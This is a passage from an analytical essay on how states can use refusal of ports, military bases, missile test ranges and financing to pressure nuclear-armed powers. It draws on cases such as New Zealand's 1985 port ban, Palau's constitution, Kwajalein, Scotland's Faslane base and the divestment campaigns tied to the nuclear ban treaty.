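Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Political Power in International Trade*, modelled 9,480 hypothetical breaks in trade for 2022 and compared the losses on each side. They found that dependence was heavily one-sided, as a core of countries could hurt those on the periphery much more than the periphery could hurt them. A small state may still hold one input that a large one can't do without, but it will probably be the weaker party if the dispute spreads to trade in general.

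### The arithmetic

A rough estimate of the damage is the refuser's share of the input multiplied by the replacement time. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the method.

| Refuser's share | Replacement time | Output lost | What the other suppliers must do to fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 months | 0.15 years' worth (about eight weeks) | Supply 11% more |
| 50% | 3 years | 1.5 years' worth | Double their supply |
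| 90% | 5 years | 4.5 years' worth | Supply ten times as much |

A host that provides a tenth of a project's capacity can therefore deprive it of about eight weeks of output, spread over a year and a half. Few governments would give up a weapons programme to avoid such a small loss. A supplier that provides 90% of the capacity and would take five years to replace can deprive the project of most of its output for those five years, and avoiding that is worth a serious concession.

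Replacement time tends to rise with the refuser's share, probably because the other suppliers have to expand more, as the last column shows. Suppliers that already meet 90% of demand can often increase output by the necessary 11% with extra shifts, but suppliers that meet only 10% would have to build an industry. Similarly, in Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's model of the world economy, a country's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of an input's entire supply. If the refuser's share falls from 90% to 70%, the others need to expand to about 3.3 times their current supply instead of ten. A target can therefore escape much of the pressure by diversifying a little, even if it still buys from the refuser.

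The share should be of the particular input, not of the project's budget. A company that makes every engine for a missile has a 100% share, even if the engines are only 5% of the missile's cost, and the missile can't be built without them.

Refusing also hurts the refuser, usually for longer than it hurts the other side. Suppose a host closes a base that brings in $100 million a year in rent and takes the other side 18 months to replace. The host loses $150 million in rent during those 18 months, and keeps losing $100 million a year after the other side has a new base. Its bargaining position is strongest just before it closes the base and has mostly gone 18 months later. A refuser that wants a concession should therefore ask for it early.

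Retaliation can cost far more than the rent. WYSU (2026) reported that President Trump threatened to cut off all trade with Spain unless it allowed American forces to use the bases. Spain refused anyway and later closed its airspace to flights involved in the war. Secretary of State Marco Rubio then said that Washington would have to re-examine its place in an alliance whose members denied it bases when it needed them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hirschman's asymmetry applies here too, because the United States could replace the two bases Spain withheld, while its threat covered Spain's access to the whole American market. A refuser should weigh such a threat by multiplying the damage it would do by the chance that the other side carries it out.

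Refusals most often fail because there are too many other suppliers. Suppose that ten states could host a facility, that any one of them would be enough, and that each refuses independently with probability 0.8. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With three possible hosts, it is 51%. For an even chance that all ten refuse, each would have to refuse with a probability of about 93%. So states that are each quite determined can still fail as a group, and a refuser gains more by choosing an input with only three suppliers than by getting slightly firmer promises from ten.

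### What the arithmetic leaves out

Stockpiles shorten the period of damage. If the project with the 18-month replacement time has stockpiled enough to cover six months of the missing supply, it loses about five weeks of output instead of eight. Substitutes also tend to arrive gradually. If the replacement arrives at a steady rate over the 18 months instead of all at the end, the eight-week loss falls to about four weeks even without a stockpile.

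A state that loses a tenth of its supply will also cut its least important uses first. An air force short of fuel can cancel training flights and keep its bombers on alert. The multiplication treats every unit of output as equally valuable, so it probably overstates the harm from small refusals. It may understate the harm from large ones, because once the unimportant uses are gone, the state has to cut important ones.

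Growth complicates the estimate. A project that doubles its capacity every year can regain a lost tenth of it in about eight weeks, though it stays behind where it would otherwise have been. If a supplier refuses to sell new machines, the project keeps those already delivered, so output holds steady at first and the damage appears later. If a project planned to double in a year and its only supplier refuses new orders, it ends the year with half the capacity it planned. A government should therefore know whether it supplies something that the project uses up continuously, like electricity, or something that lasts for years.

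Partial refusal works much better where capacity is scarce. The calculation for ten hosts depends heavily on the assumption that one willing host can take all the work, which is reasonable for a test range but wrong for anything large. If each host had room for only a tenth of the project, eight refusals on average would remove 80% of the capacity it needed, and the two states that agreed could not make up the difference.

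Hosts also watch one another. If all ten copied the first to decide, the chance of a complete refusal would be 80% rather than 11%. If they copied one another only partly, it would be somewhere in between. Several NATO members restricted American use of their bases during the Iran war. About four weeks after Spain first refused, Italy turned away American military aircraft bound for the Middle East from Sigonella in Sicily (Kington, 2026, *Italy turns away Middle East-bound US military aircraft from Sicily stopover*). Italy said such use fell outside existing agreements and needed parliament's approval, so it isn't clear that Spain's example influenced the decision. Britain also refused at first, but authorised the use of its bases for "collective self-defence" a day or so after the attacks began.

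Each refusal can also make the next one harder. As fewer willing hosts remain, the refused state can afford to offer each of them more money, and the last can demand almost any price. The probability of 0.8 is therefore too optimistic for the states that decide last.

### Conditional and unconditional refusal

A state that refuses conditionally makes a demand and keeps its port closed until the other side meets it. If the refusal is unconditional, no concession will reopen the port. The ban treaty is an unconditional refusal, since its parties promise "never under any circumstances" to do what it forbids.

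Portugal's dictator António Salazar used conditional refusal skillfully. In 1961 the United States backed a UN Security Council resolution calling for reform and an inquiry in Angola, then a Portuguese colony. The American military didn't want to lose its bases in the Azores, a group of Portuguese islands in the mid-Atlantic, and it pressured the White House into changing its position early in 1962. Portugal then left the status of the bases unsettled for the rest of the decade to keep its leverage, according to Cooley (2005). It never had to close them, because the possibility of closure was enough when the Azores had few substitutes and a single owner.

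A party to the ban treaty can't relax its refusal of nuclear weapons in return for concessions. It may not offer to store an ally's bombs in exchange for a smaller arsenal, or let in one nuclear-armed submarine as a reward for good behaviour. States that join therefore give up much of their leverage, if leverage means getting something in return.

Joining the treaty makes a state's refusal more credible. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can become stronger by losing the freedom to concede. An ally has a reason to keep pressing and raising its offer while a minister is free to open the port, but may decide that pressing is a waste of time if opening it would break a treaty and a criminal law. This works only if the ally knows about the commitment and the commitment is hard to undo. The ban treaty meets the first condition because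 it is public. It meets the second less well, because a party can withdraw after a year's notice. Even constitutional bans can be relaxed, as Palau's was by its voters.

A refusal can also conflict with a firm policy on the other side. In the 1980s, New Zealand banned nuclear weapons from its ports, while the United States Navy would not say which of its ships carried them. Neither country could give way without abandoning a general policy, so the visits stopped. A firm refusal may therefore keep the weapons out without changing the other side's arsenal.

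Refusing and bargaining differ less in practice than in theory, because the treaty forbids hosting nuclear weapons but not the ships or aircraft that might carry them. A nuclear-armed state can regain access by sending those ships and aircraft without the weapons. So the refusal does come with a demand, but the demand is fixed, and a state that only partly meets it gets no access. A party to the treaty can also still bargain over things the treaty doesn't cover, such as conventional exercises or fuel for power stations.

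An umbrella state that hosts foreign nuclear weapons can also threaten to join the treaty. The threat gives it leverage only until it joins, so a government that wants a concession in exchange for staying out would have to negotiate before it signs. A government that mainly wants the weapons gone, and expects years of pressure to accept them again, has more reason to bind itself by joining.

### When hosts of military bases bargain well

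Research on foreign military bases offers the closest evidence on such bargaining, although most of it concerns American bases and conventional forces. Cooley stresses the host's political system. Dictators such as Salazar and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines could keep access uncertain and extract favours in return for it. When a dictatorship falls, its base agreements are at risk, because new leaders have a strong reason to attack a deal that helped keep the old ones in power. The Philippine Senate rejected a new base treaty in 1991, five years after Marcos fell, and the American forces left the following year. According to Cooley, agreements with mature democracies last longest.

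Spain and Italy fit this account better than they seem to. Both are mature democracies, and both refused particular missions in 2026 without ending their basing agreements. In August the United States was expanding its capacity for B-52 bombers at Morón, one of the two bases that Spain had closed to the war, so it evidently still expects to use the base (Altman and Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain*). The expansion may also be evidence that a narrow refusal harms the host less than the threats made at the time suggest.

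Other scholars put more weight on what the host wants from the United States. In *Are US Military Bases Overseas Crucial Assets or Risky Liabilities?*, a roundtable by Blankenship, Preble and colleagues, the political scientist Brian Blankenship distinguishes hosts that want American troops for protection from hosts that want aid or other favours. Hosts that want protection seldom refuse. South Korea resisted American withdrawals in the 1970s even though it doubted American promises, and Poland has pushed for a permanent base. Countries further from danger, as in southern Europe, can refuse at less risk, and Blankenship concludes that the bases Washington should worry about losing are in countries that need it less. This explains Spain at least as well as the type of government does, and it suggests that frightened allies are unlikely to be the ones that have American nuclear weapons removed.

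Competition between great powers helps a host that wants a better price. *The Market for Foreign Bases* (Joyce and Blankenship, 2024) studies what the United States pays for access in Africa and looks more closely at Djibouti, where China also has a base. In a discussion of this work for the Cato Institute, they describe how such rivalry makes access more expensive. Competition is less useful to a host that wants to refuse, because a rival bidder raises the sum that the host must turn down. A host that expels one nuclear-armed state only to admit another has also achieved nothing for disarmament.

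In 2003 the United States offered Turkey a special aid package of $6 billion in return for help with the invasion of Iraq, as Yeo (2017) recounts in *The Politics of Overseas Military Bases*. Tens of thousands of people protested, and the Turkish parliament voted the plan down despite the offer. Turkey controlled the only practical route for a large ground attack from the north, and the United States had no time to find another, so this was a strong refusal by the first two questions. But the United States could invade without a northern front, and weeks later it did so from the south. A refuser should therefore ask whether the project needs the input before working out how much of it the refusal removes.

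Even a successful eviction may change the form of a military presence more than its reach. In the same roundtable by Blankenship and colleagues, Marcel Anduiza Pimentel points to Central America and the Caribbean, where host states closed many large American bases over the past century. The United States mostly replaced them with smaller, less formal arrangements, such as temporary deployments and shared airfields, which attract less scrutiny from the host's parliament and public. A ban that covers only permanent bases would still allow these arrangements.

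## Refusing ports, bases and test ranges

Governments were keeping nuclear weapons off their territory decades before the ban treaty, so the four questions can be tested against real cases. New Zealand and Palau did so by law. The Marshall Islands and Kazakhstan lease out ranges where nuclear-armed states test missiles, and neither has closed its range. Scotland's government planned to evict Britain's nuclear submarines but never gained the power to do it. None of these cases led a nuclear-armed state to give up its arsenal, though a Scottish refusal could have caused Britain serious trouble.

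### New Zealand and USS Buchanan

David Lange's Labour Party won New Zealand's election in July 1984 and set out to ban nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. Until then, American warships had routinely visited under ANZUS, the 1951 security treaty between Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Late in 1984 the United States tested the new government by requesting a visit from USS Buchanan, according to the government history site NZHistory. The Buchanan was an oil-burning destroyer that could fire nuclear anti-submarine rockets, and the US Navy would not say whether it had any aboard. New Zealand asked for a ship that couldn't carry nuclear weapons, as Hans Kristensen recounts in *In Warming US-NZ Relations, Outdated Nuclear Policy Remains Unnecessary Irritant*. The Americans declined, and New Zealand turned the Buchanan away on 4 February 1985.

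The ship was in Sydney by March. New Zealand had supplied a small share of what the fleet needed, and the fleet replaced it within weeks. *U.S. and New Zealand* (Alves 1984), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, had warned that losing New Zealand's ports would have serious consequences for American security, but it describes ships calling there for fuel, supplies and rest, which Australian harbours also offered. The refusal could have made the navy's work in the south-west Pacific difficult only if Australia had refused as well, and Australia sided with Washington.

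New Zealand lost more. Time's *A Rise in the Temperature* reported cuts in joint exercises, American training and some intelligence sharing. In August 1986, after a meeting with Australia in San Francisco, the United States suspended its security obligations to New Zealand "pending adequate corrective measures", as NZPA's *U.S. suspends treaty tie* reported. Secretary of State George Shultz said the two countries parted as friends, "but we part on security matters". Washington did not impose trade sanctions, which would have hurt New Zealand, a farming exporter, far more than the loss of naval exercises.

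New Zealand's parliament wrote the ban into law in 1987. Under the act, the prime minister may let a foreign warship into the country's internal waters only if satisfied that it carries no nuclear weapons. The act also bars any ship "whose propulsion is wholly or partly dependent on nuclear power" (quoted in Gillespie 2026, *Why a US 'freeloading' claim has put the heat on NZ's independent foreign policy*). Ships may still pass through the territorial sea without stopping, so the act preserves the right of passage that complicated negotiations over the nuclear ban treaty.

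### Neither confirming nor denying

The American policy behind the quarrel is to neither confirm nor deny that a particular ship, aircraft or base has nuclear weapons. Kristensen writes that the policy, which emerged in the 1950s, was first meant to blunt protests during port visits in Europe, and that officials later defended it as a way to protect against terrorists and complicate Soviet planning. A 2006 navy instruction quoted by the Federation of American Scientists forbids staff to disclose even "rumor, or speculation" about whether any ship has nuclear weapons.

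The navy has to stay silent about every ship. If it told New Zealand that one destroyer carried no nuclear weapons and then declined to say so about the next, everyone would infer that the next one was carrying them. New Zealand meant to judge each ship for itself and announce the result, without asking the navy for a declaration. But an announcement from a well-informed ally would have revealed much the same information, so the policy required the host to stay silent too.

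Many host governments were glad not to know whether visiting American ships carried nuclear weapons. If their voters disliked the weapons, they could ban them and still welcome the ships. CSIS's *Nuclear Alliances, the NPR, and the Curious Case of New Zealand* points out that the ships' specifications made it fairly easy to deduce which ones carried the weapons, and concludes that giving allied governments political cover mattered more than military secrecy.

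Some governments privately waived their own bans. Denmark barred nuclear weapons from its soil in peacetime, but when the Americans approached Prime Minister H. C. Hansen about Greenland in November 1957, he replied with an informal paper saying, in effect, that he had no comment. Washington took this as permission and kept nuclear weapons at Thule Air Base until 1965. The Danish public learned of the paper in 1995. In Japan, an official panel confirmed in 2010 that past governments had tacitly allowed American ships to bring nuclear weapons into port, despite a declared policy against it. Neither country repealed its ban, so a ban that rests on the government's word can fail for decades while officially in force. A minister's refusal to ask what visiting forces are carrying is a warning sign.

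New Zealand's offer to check ships openly therefore threatened an arrangement that covered ports worldwide. Leslie Gelb, a former assistant secretary of state, wrote in The New York Times that unless Washington was firm with its allies, "one will run away and then the next". The Christian Science Monitor's *New Zealand makes waves for US Navy* reported that Washington was worried about Japan in particular. New Zealand had almost no leverage from its ports but more from the example it set, and the United States punished it partly to discourage others from following.

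Kristensen thinks the punishment failed because the dispute still spread. In April 1988 the Danish Social Democrats proposed that the letter clearing each foreign warship for a visit state that Denmark did not permit nuclear weapons, and that the captain be told this. According to Nukestrat, captains would not have had to disclose anything, but the government still opposed the reminder and called an election over it. In 1990 Sweden's governing party decided to enforce the country's ban after a study found that American ships had routinely carried nuclear weapons into Swedish ports.

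I read these two cases as weaker support than Kristensen does.

Denmark's prime minister, Poul Schlüter, stayed in office after the election, and Sweden had no alliance treaty with the United States to lose. No other ally closed its ports as New Zealand had, so punishing New Zealand may have achieved much of what Washington wanted.

### Whether American policy changed

The United States took nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines by 1992, and in 1994 it gave up the ability to put them back on surface ships. This met New Zealand's condition on weapons for most of the fleet, but New Zealand had little to do with the decision. President George H. W. Bush announced the withdrawal in September 1991, weeks after the failed coup in Moscow, mainly to get the Soviet Union to withdraw its own short-range weapons. Disputes over port visits may have made the US navy more willing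 to give up its weapons.

The ships stayed away for another 24 years. Kristensen attributes this to the policy of silence and to a "one-fleet" rule, under which the navy sent no ships to a place that barred some of them. Relations thawed in 2012, when Defense Secretary Leon Panetta visited New Zealand and eased the limits on its navy's visits to American bases. In July 2016 Vice President Joe Biden announced the first American port call since the rift (Stars and Stripes, *US Navy to return to New Zealand after 30-year rift over nukes*, 2016). Prime Minister John Key approved the visit under the 1987 act, and the destroyer USS Sampson arrived that November.

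Washington had thus accepted the public judgment by New Zealand that it had rejected in 1985, though by then it gave up nothing by doing so. Both governments still disclose little. When USS Blue Ridge, a command ship, visited Wellington in May 2025, a member of the public asked what the government knew about its nuclear capability. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's reply, *OIA 30165* (2025), explains that officials assess each ship independently from a range of sources and need not ask the Americans to verify anything. The ministry had published no advice on the ship's nuclear capability, and it withheld parts of the American request for the visit.

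Such discretion is harmless while surface ships carry no nuclear weapons. It would matter more once the navy has its new nuclear cruise missile, which Larsen and Wirtz (2025) describe in *Neither Confirm nor Deny* as a challenge to the navy's long-standing public statements. The attack submarines that are due to carry the missile are all nuclear-powered, so New Zealand's ban on nuclear propulsion will keep them out whatever weapons they carry. Officials can enforce the ban without secret information, because a submarine's power source is no secret. Australia has no such ban, and its government speaks of "understanding and respecting" American silence while it prepares to host more of these submarines, according to Nautilus Institute's *Performing Fealty in a Nuclear Alliance*.

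New Zealanders still argue about what they gave up by going nuclear-free. Winston Peters, then foreign minister, said in September 2026 that "costs did occur" but did not specify them, according to Oliver's *Not without costs* (2026). The New Zealand Initiative's *NZ's nuclear superstition makes no sense* identifies the most obvious loss, Washington's active commitment to defend the country. American pressure also continues. In July 2026 the new American ambassador, Jared Novelly, said he would love to see nuclear ships in New Zealand waters, according to Otago Daily Times' *US ambassador targets nuclear-free policy* (2026). He added that he had seen no appetite for changing the law, and Prime Minister Christopher Luxon had ruled out a change weeks earlier. The act has outlasted governments of both main parties, probably because it is popular and because no foreign aid depends on repealing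 it.

### Palau's 75% rule

Palau, a group of islands east of the Philippines, was much less able to hold out. The United States still administered the islands for the United Nations when 92% of voters approved a constitution in 1979. The constitution requires three-quarters of the votes in a referendum to approve an agreement that authorises the use, testing, storage or disposal of nuclear weapons. A second clause, which appears in International IDEA's *Requirements for a referendum to pass*, applies the same threshold to the weapons themselves.

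The United States objected to the constitution immediately. A new convention drafted a different one, but voters rejected it and reaffirmed the original, according to the advocacy group Cultural Survival. The United States then negotiated a Compact of Free Association, under which Palau would govern itself and receive aid while the United States handled its defence. The compact came into conflict with the constitution because American forces wanted to bring ships and aircraft to Palau without saying whether they carried nuclear weapons, as was their usual practice.

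In February 1986, 72.19% of voters approved the compact, but a special appeals court ruled that this was not enough, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Not Enough Voters Approved Pact With U.S., Palau Tribunal Rules*. Palauans voted on the compact seven times between 1983 and 1990, and each time it won a majority but not the required three-quarters. Nuclear Monitor's *Palau* (1994), a campaigners' account, attributes the repeated votes to American pressure. Some of that pressure was financial. In 1987 Palau's government ran short of funds and laid off about 900 employees, and some opponents of the compact faced threats and violence.

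In 1992 voters amended the constitution to lower the threshold for approving the compact to a simple majority. About 68% voted for it the next year, and it took effect on 1 October 1994. Contemporary estimates put the aid that came with it at some $450 million over 15 years, or about $30,000 for each of Palau's roughly 15,000 people.

Amending Palau's constitution took only a majority of the votes, together with majorities in three-quarters of the country's 16 states. About 62% of voters could therefore remove the 75% requirement that 72% had failed to meet. Other drafters can protect a ban much better by also requiring 75% to change the rule itself.

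Palau's refusal could hardly have hurt the United States, which had no major base there. American planners saw the islands as a fallback in case they lost their bases in the Philippines. The United States lost those bases in 1992 and managed with Guam, Japan and Singapore. Guam is American territory, so no foreign government could have denied the United States access to it. Palau waited eight years longer than the Marshall Islands for its compact and the money that came with it.

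The compact kept part of the ban. It forbids the United States to use, test or store nuclear weapons in Palau, but lets it operate nuclear-capable and nuclear-powered ships and aircraft there without confirming or denying whether they carry such weapons. Palau therefore gave up the ability to check visiting ships and aircraft. It joined the ban treaty in 2018.

### Two missile ranges, in the Marshall Islands and Kazakhstan

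The United States exploded 67 nuclear devices in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. The country voted for the text of the ban treaty in 2017 but has not joined. One obstacle is the range it hosts at Kwajalein Atoll, where American long-range missiles come down. Three unarmed missiles flew there in February, May and November 2025. The last, a Minuteman III, travelled 6,760 kilometres from California. Norwegian People's Aid considers such tests assistance with developing and possessing nuclear weapons, and says they would have to stop if the Marshall Islands joined. The range could stay open for other work.

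The Marshall Islands could lose a great deal by refusing these tests. Under the compact terms agreed in 2023, the United States is to provide about $2.3 billion over 20 years, an average of $115 million a year, or close to $3,000 for each of the roughly 40,000 inhabitants. Marshallese citizens may also live and work in the United States without a visa. The Kwajalein agreement runs to 2066, and the United States can extend it for another 20 years. It brings jobs and separate payments for the landowners.

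The compact also makes the United States responsible for the country's defence and requires the Marshall Islands to refrain from actions that Washington determines, after consultation, to be incompatible with that responsibility. Washington could argue that this rules out closing the range to nuclear missiles. It might not cut off the aid, but a government this dependent on it would be taking a large risk. A sympathetic donor would have to offer protection for many years, since a single grant would not replace decades of income.

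Kwajalein would be harder to replace than New Zealand's harbours. It is valuable for the radars and other instruments that track a warhead's final descent, and building an equivalent elsewhere would probably take years. Missiles already in their silos would still work in the meantime, but the United States would lose some of its evidence that they do, so the harm would build up slowly. The harm would be greater while engineers were developing a new missile, as they are now with Sentinel, the Minuteman's successor.

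The Americans could also aim at open ocean and record the results from ships and aircraft, with some loss of quality. Associated Press' *China test-launches a ballistic missile in the South Pacific and raises regional concerns* (2026) reported that a Chinese submarine launched a long-range missile there in July 2026. The launch showed that a missile test does not need a foreign host. A refusal at Kwajalein would therefore make testing slower and more expensive but would not end it.

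Kazakhstan, a party to the ban treaty, faces a similar choice over the Sary-Shagan test range, which the Soviet Union founded in 1956 and Russia now holds on a long lease. Kazakhstan breached the treaty in 2024 and returned to compliance in 2025, apparently only because Russia sent no missile there that year. Another launch could put Kazakhstan in breach again.

Russia sends most of its long-range test missiles to its own Kura range in Kamchatka. It has also been building a test base at Severo-Yeniseysky, in Siberia, which Norwegian People's Aid says could let it avoid testing in Kazakhstan. Major construction may have finished by the end of 2024, though Russia does not appear to have used the site yet. Once the base works, Kazakhstan could forbid Russian missile tests at little risk, but doing so would have little effect on Russia. Satellites can often reveal a planned relocation early,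 by photographing the new buildings well before the military leaves the old ones.

Until then, Kazakhstan has to weigh the treaty against its dependence on Russia. Most of its oil exports cross Russian territory, so Russian retaliation could cost it far more than the rent it would lose on a test range. Closing Sary-Shagan altogether would invite that retaliation, and the treaty does not require it. A lease clause excluding missiles built for nuclear warheads would be enough to comply, and Russia could keep testing missile defences there.

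### Scotland and the submarine base

Submarines based at Faslane, near Glasgow, carry all of Britain's nuclear weapons. The warheads are loaded at Coulport, a depot a few miles away. Before the independence referendum of September 2014, the Scottish government promised to seek to remove the submarines and warheads from an independent Scotland by 2020. Voters rejected independence by 55% to 45%, so the plan was never tested. The plan is still the best-studied example of a refusal that would have been hard to get around.

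*Relocation, Relocation, Relocation* (Chalmers and Chalmers, 2014), a study for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence research institute in London, examined where the submarines could go. Devonport, in Plymouth, already serviced nuclear-powered submarines and could probably take the nuclear-armed ones within a decade. Coulport would be harder to replace because no other site in Britain resembled it. It has storage for warheads and missiles and a floating jetty built to withstand earthquakes and explosions.

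The depot also needs to be far from large populations, in case a missile catches fire during loading. That ruled out Plymouth, which has 260,000 inhabitants. Milford Haven in Wales was ruled out because of its gas terminals. The most plausible site was near Falmouth in Cornwall, almost 50 nautical miles from Devonport. The authors expected strong opposition from the town, which depends partly on tourism. They estimated that a new depot would take ten to fifteen years to complete once a site was chosen.

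On those figures, a search that began just after the referendum would have produced a working depot between 2024 and 2029. The Scottish deadline was April 2020, so Britain would have had no depot for roughly four to nine years. No other case here involves a gap nearly that long. Scotland was the only supplier of something Britain could not operate without for long, and replacing it would have taken far longer than the notice allowed.

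Money was less of an obstacle. Chalmers and Chalmers based their estimate on the rebuilding of Faslane and Coulport for the current submarines. That work cost about £2.8 billion in 2012/13 prices and ran 72% over its original estimate. Allowing for rising construction costs, they estimated that the move would cost £3 billion to £4 billion. Cancelling planned work in Scotland would save about £500 million. Their figures leave out buying and clearing land, so the full cost would probably have been higher. Even so, £4 billion was less than a quarter of the £18 billion Britain then expected to spend on new submarines.

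Other estimates vary widely. In *The Referendum on Separation for Scotland*, Parliament's Scottish Affairs Committee struggled to establish a cost because most witnesses expected a huge bill, while one thought a new home would be fairly cheap. Some predictions reached £50 billion. In 2019, Malcolm Chalmers still put the cost of the move at more than £3 billion, according to RUSI's *Will independent Scotland claim Britain's nuclear deterrent leaving UK defenceless?* (2019).

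Britain would not have needed another country's permission to move the submarines to England. English towns could object, but ministers can take over urgent planning decisions of national importance. Local refusal had failed before in Scotland, where work on new roads to Coulport continued in the 1980s despite a regional council's anti-nuclear objection. A move to foreign ports was less likely. Chalmers argued in a later letter to The Times (RUSI, *Letters to the Editor*) that basing the submarines in the United States or France would be impossible to reconcile with an independent deterrent. He also argued that Edinburgh could never accept a "nuclear Gibraltar", a British enclave on the Clyde.

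Scotland would have had its own reasons to compromise. Moving the base could have taken up to 8,000 jobs to England, and the Scottish government wanted to join NATO, but either Britain or the United States could have vetoed its membership. Chalmers and Chalmers suggested tying the move to the arrival of the new submarines, then due from 2028. They judged that the difficulties would influence Britain's debate about keeping nuclear weapons but not be severe enough to decide it.

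That judgment is convincing for a move on a negotiated timetable, which would have given Britain most of the time it needed, but less so for an eviction in 2020. Scotland's leverage depended almost entirely on the date, and each year it conceded in the negotiations would have given Britain another year to prepare a new depot.

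## Refusing money to the makers of nuclear weapons

Few states have a naval base or missile range to close, but many have banks, insurers and pension funds. Private companies do much of the work on the American, British and French arsenals, and they borrow from banks and sell shares to investors around the world. A government can bar its financial firms from dealing with these companies, or tell its own state fund to sell their shares. The ban treaty may already require its parties to do some of this, depending on how the word "assist" is read.

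### Whether financing is assistance

ICAN agrees with Cuba that the ban on assistance covers financing, although the treaty's text doesn't mention it. In 2022, 37 investors managing about €230 billion took the same view by signing ICAN and Etica Funds' *Open Statement to the First Meeting of States Parties*. The statement argues that it would be illogical to ban the production of nuclear weapons but allow the financing that makes it possible. It also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the same wording on assistance, and a legal commentary that counts help given "through financial resources" as assistance. The commentary is about help for someone who is resolved to do what the convention forbids, which fits a loan to a weapons programme better than a small shareholding in Boeing, which also makes airliners.

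Norwegian People's Aid reads the treaty more narrowly. It counts a loan earmarked for nuclear weapons work as assistance, and also a significant or controlling stake in a company that makes the weapons, but not an ordinary purchase of shares. This fits the general test, under which a contribution must be significant. Someone who buys a hundred shares in Northrop Grumman on the stock exchange pays the previous owner, not the company. A bank that lends to the company does give it money, as does an underwriter that buys its new bonds to resell.

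The narrow reading is easy to get around, because companies usually borrow for general purposes. Even when a contract restricts a loan to civilian projects, the loan frees the company's other cash for missiles. Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Nuclear weapon producers*, from a campaign run by ICAN and the Dutch peace organisation PAX, concludes that such clauses can't keep borrowed money out of weapons work. The broad reading solves this problem, but it treats every pension fund that owns a little of Boeing as helping to make nuclear weapons. A party could reasonably take a middle course by forbidding all new loans and underwriting for companies that make key components, whatever the stated purpose, and leaving small shareholdings to each fund's own policy.

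### The cluster munitions precedent

The parties could settle the question by declaring how they read the treaty, as many parties to the cluster munitions convention did. By October 2017, 30 of the 119 states that had joined that convention had declared that its ban on assistance covers investment in producers, according to PAX and ICAN's *Building on the Ban*. Ten more had passed laws against such investment. Belgium was the first, in 2007, before the convention existed. The others were Ireland, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Samoa, Spain and Switzerland. Italy followed in 2021. Germany, Japan and Sweden held that the convention doesn't forbid investment.

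These laws vary widely in strength. Ireland's covers only public money. New Zealand made it a crime to provide or invest funds knowing that they will go into making cluster munitions, and its legislators borrowed the wording from the convention against financing terrorism. Switzerland bans direct financing, but bans indirect financing only when the investor uses it to evade the law. The Dutch rule exempts funds that track a stock market index if cluster munition makers are less than 5% of the index. A similar exemption for nuclear weapons would permit much of the current investment in their makers, because index funds are among the biggest owners of these companies, which are a small part of any broad index.

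Of the eleven states that ban investment in cluster munitions, only four (Ireland, New Zealand, Samoa, and Saint Kitts and Nevis) have joined the nuclear ban treaty. Three of the others, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands, host American nuclear bombs. They had already given up cluster munitions, so banning investment in them was much easier than banning investment in a weapon their defence policy relies on.

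### Where the money comes from

PAX and ICAN regularly publish a count of the institutions that finance nuclear weapon makers. They first list the companies most heavily involved. They then search company reports and financial databases for banks that lent to them or underwrote their shares and bonds, and for investors that own at least 0.5% of a company's shares or bonds. The threshold keeps the list manageable, since 0.1% would have put nearly 3,000 institutions on it, according to Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Who invests?* The figures for the last three editions come from PAX and ICAN's *At Great Cost* (2025) and Muñoz and Snyder's *Investing in the Arms Race* (2026).

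| Data up to | Institutions | Shares and bonds held | Loans and underwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 287 | $477 billion | $276 billion |
| August 2024 | 260 | $514 billion | $270 billion |
| September 2025 | 301 | $709 billion | $300 billion |

The sums include every dollar lent to or invested in a company, even one that does mostly civilian work, so they greatly overstate the money that goes to nuclear weapons. They also leave out small holdings and government financing.

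The number of institutions financing nuclear weapons makers fell from 287 to 260, but the value of the holdings rose by almost $37 billion over the same period, so capital had not left the industry. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, nevertheless called the fall an "exodus of capital". The next count found 301 institutions. Some of that rise may be due to changes in the list of companies, which the researchers expanded from 24 to 25, because both newcomers, Amentum and BWX Technologies, brought their own lenders and shareholders. Higher share prices probably explain most of the increase in value, since they raise the value of a fund's holding even if the fund buys no shares. Loans are a better measure of new money, and they hardly changed, at $205 billion in one count and $208 billion in the next.

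The nationality of the financiers matters more to a state considering refusal. Muñoz and Snyder found only three financiers from states that have joined the ban treaty, all South African. Two asset managers held a combined $111 million in shares and bonds, and Standard Bank provided $74 million in loans or underwriting. The total of $185 million is about $1 in every $5,500 that the researchers counted, so losing all three financiers would probably have no noticeable effect on the companies.

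Ireland could matter more than it appears to in the count, because the researchers assign every holding to the parent company. Large American asset managers register many of their European funds in Ireland, which is a party to the treaty, so an Irish law against investing in nuclear weapon makers could in principle apply to those funds. The managers might then move the funds to Luxembourg, the other main home for such funds in Europe, and keep the same shares.

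Umbrella states supply more money. Japan's three largest banks provided about $32 billion, or 11% of all loans and underwriting. If they withdrew, the other lenders would have to supply 12% more to replace them, and a large company can usually arrange a loan within months. Most of the money is American. Eight of the ten largest investors are based in the United States, and the top ten hold 67% of the shares and bonds. No foreign government can make Vanguard or BlackRock sell the shares they hold for American savers.

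In 2016 PAX and ICAN found no significant financier of nuclear weapons makers from Latin America or Africa, where regional treaties ban the weapons, and suggested that governments or banks there might be applying those treaties to investment. These regions' smaller financial industries are a likelier explanation. South African institutions have since appeared on the list of financiers, although the African treaty hasn't changed.

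### Funds that sold and funds that are buying again

ABP, the pension fund for Dutch government and education workers, announced in January 2018 that it would sell its investments in nuclear weapon makers. The ban treaty was then six months old, and campaigners gave it some of the credit. ABP dropped tobacco companies in the same decision, so a broader change in its ethical policy probably explains as much as the treaty does. Its holdings in the two groups were worth about €3.3 billion in total. ABP isn't among the significant investors in the 2026 count.

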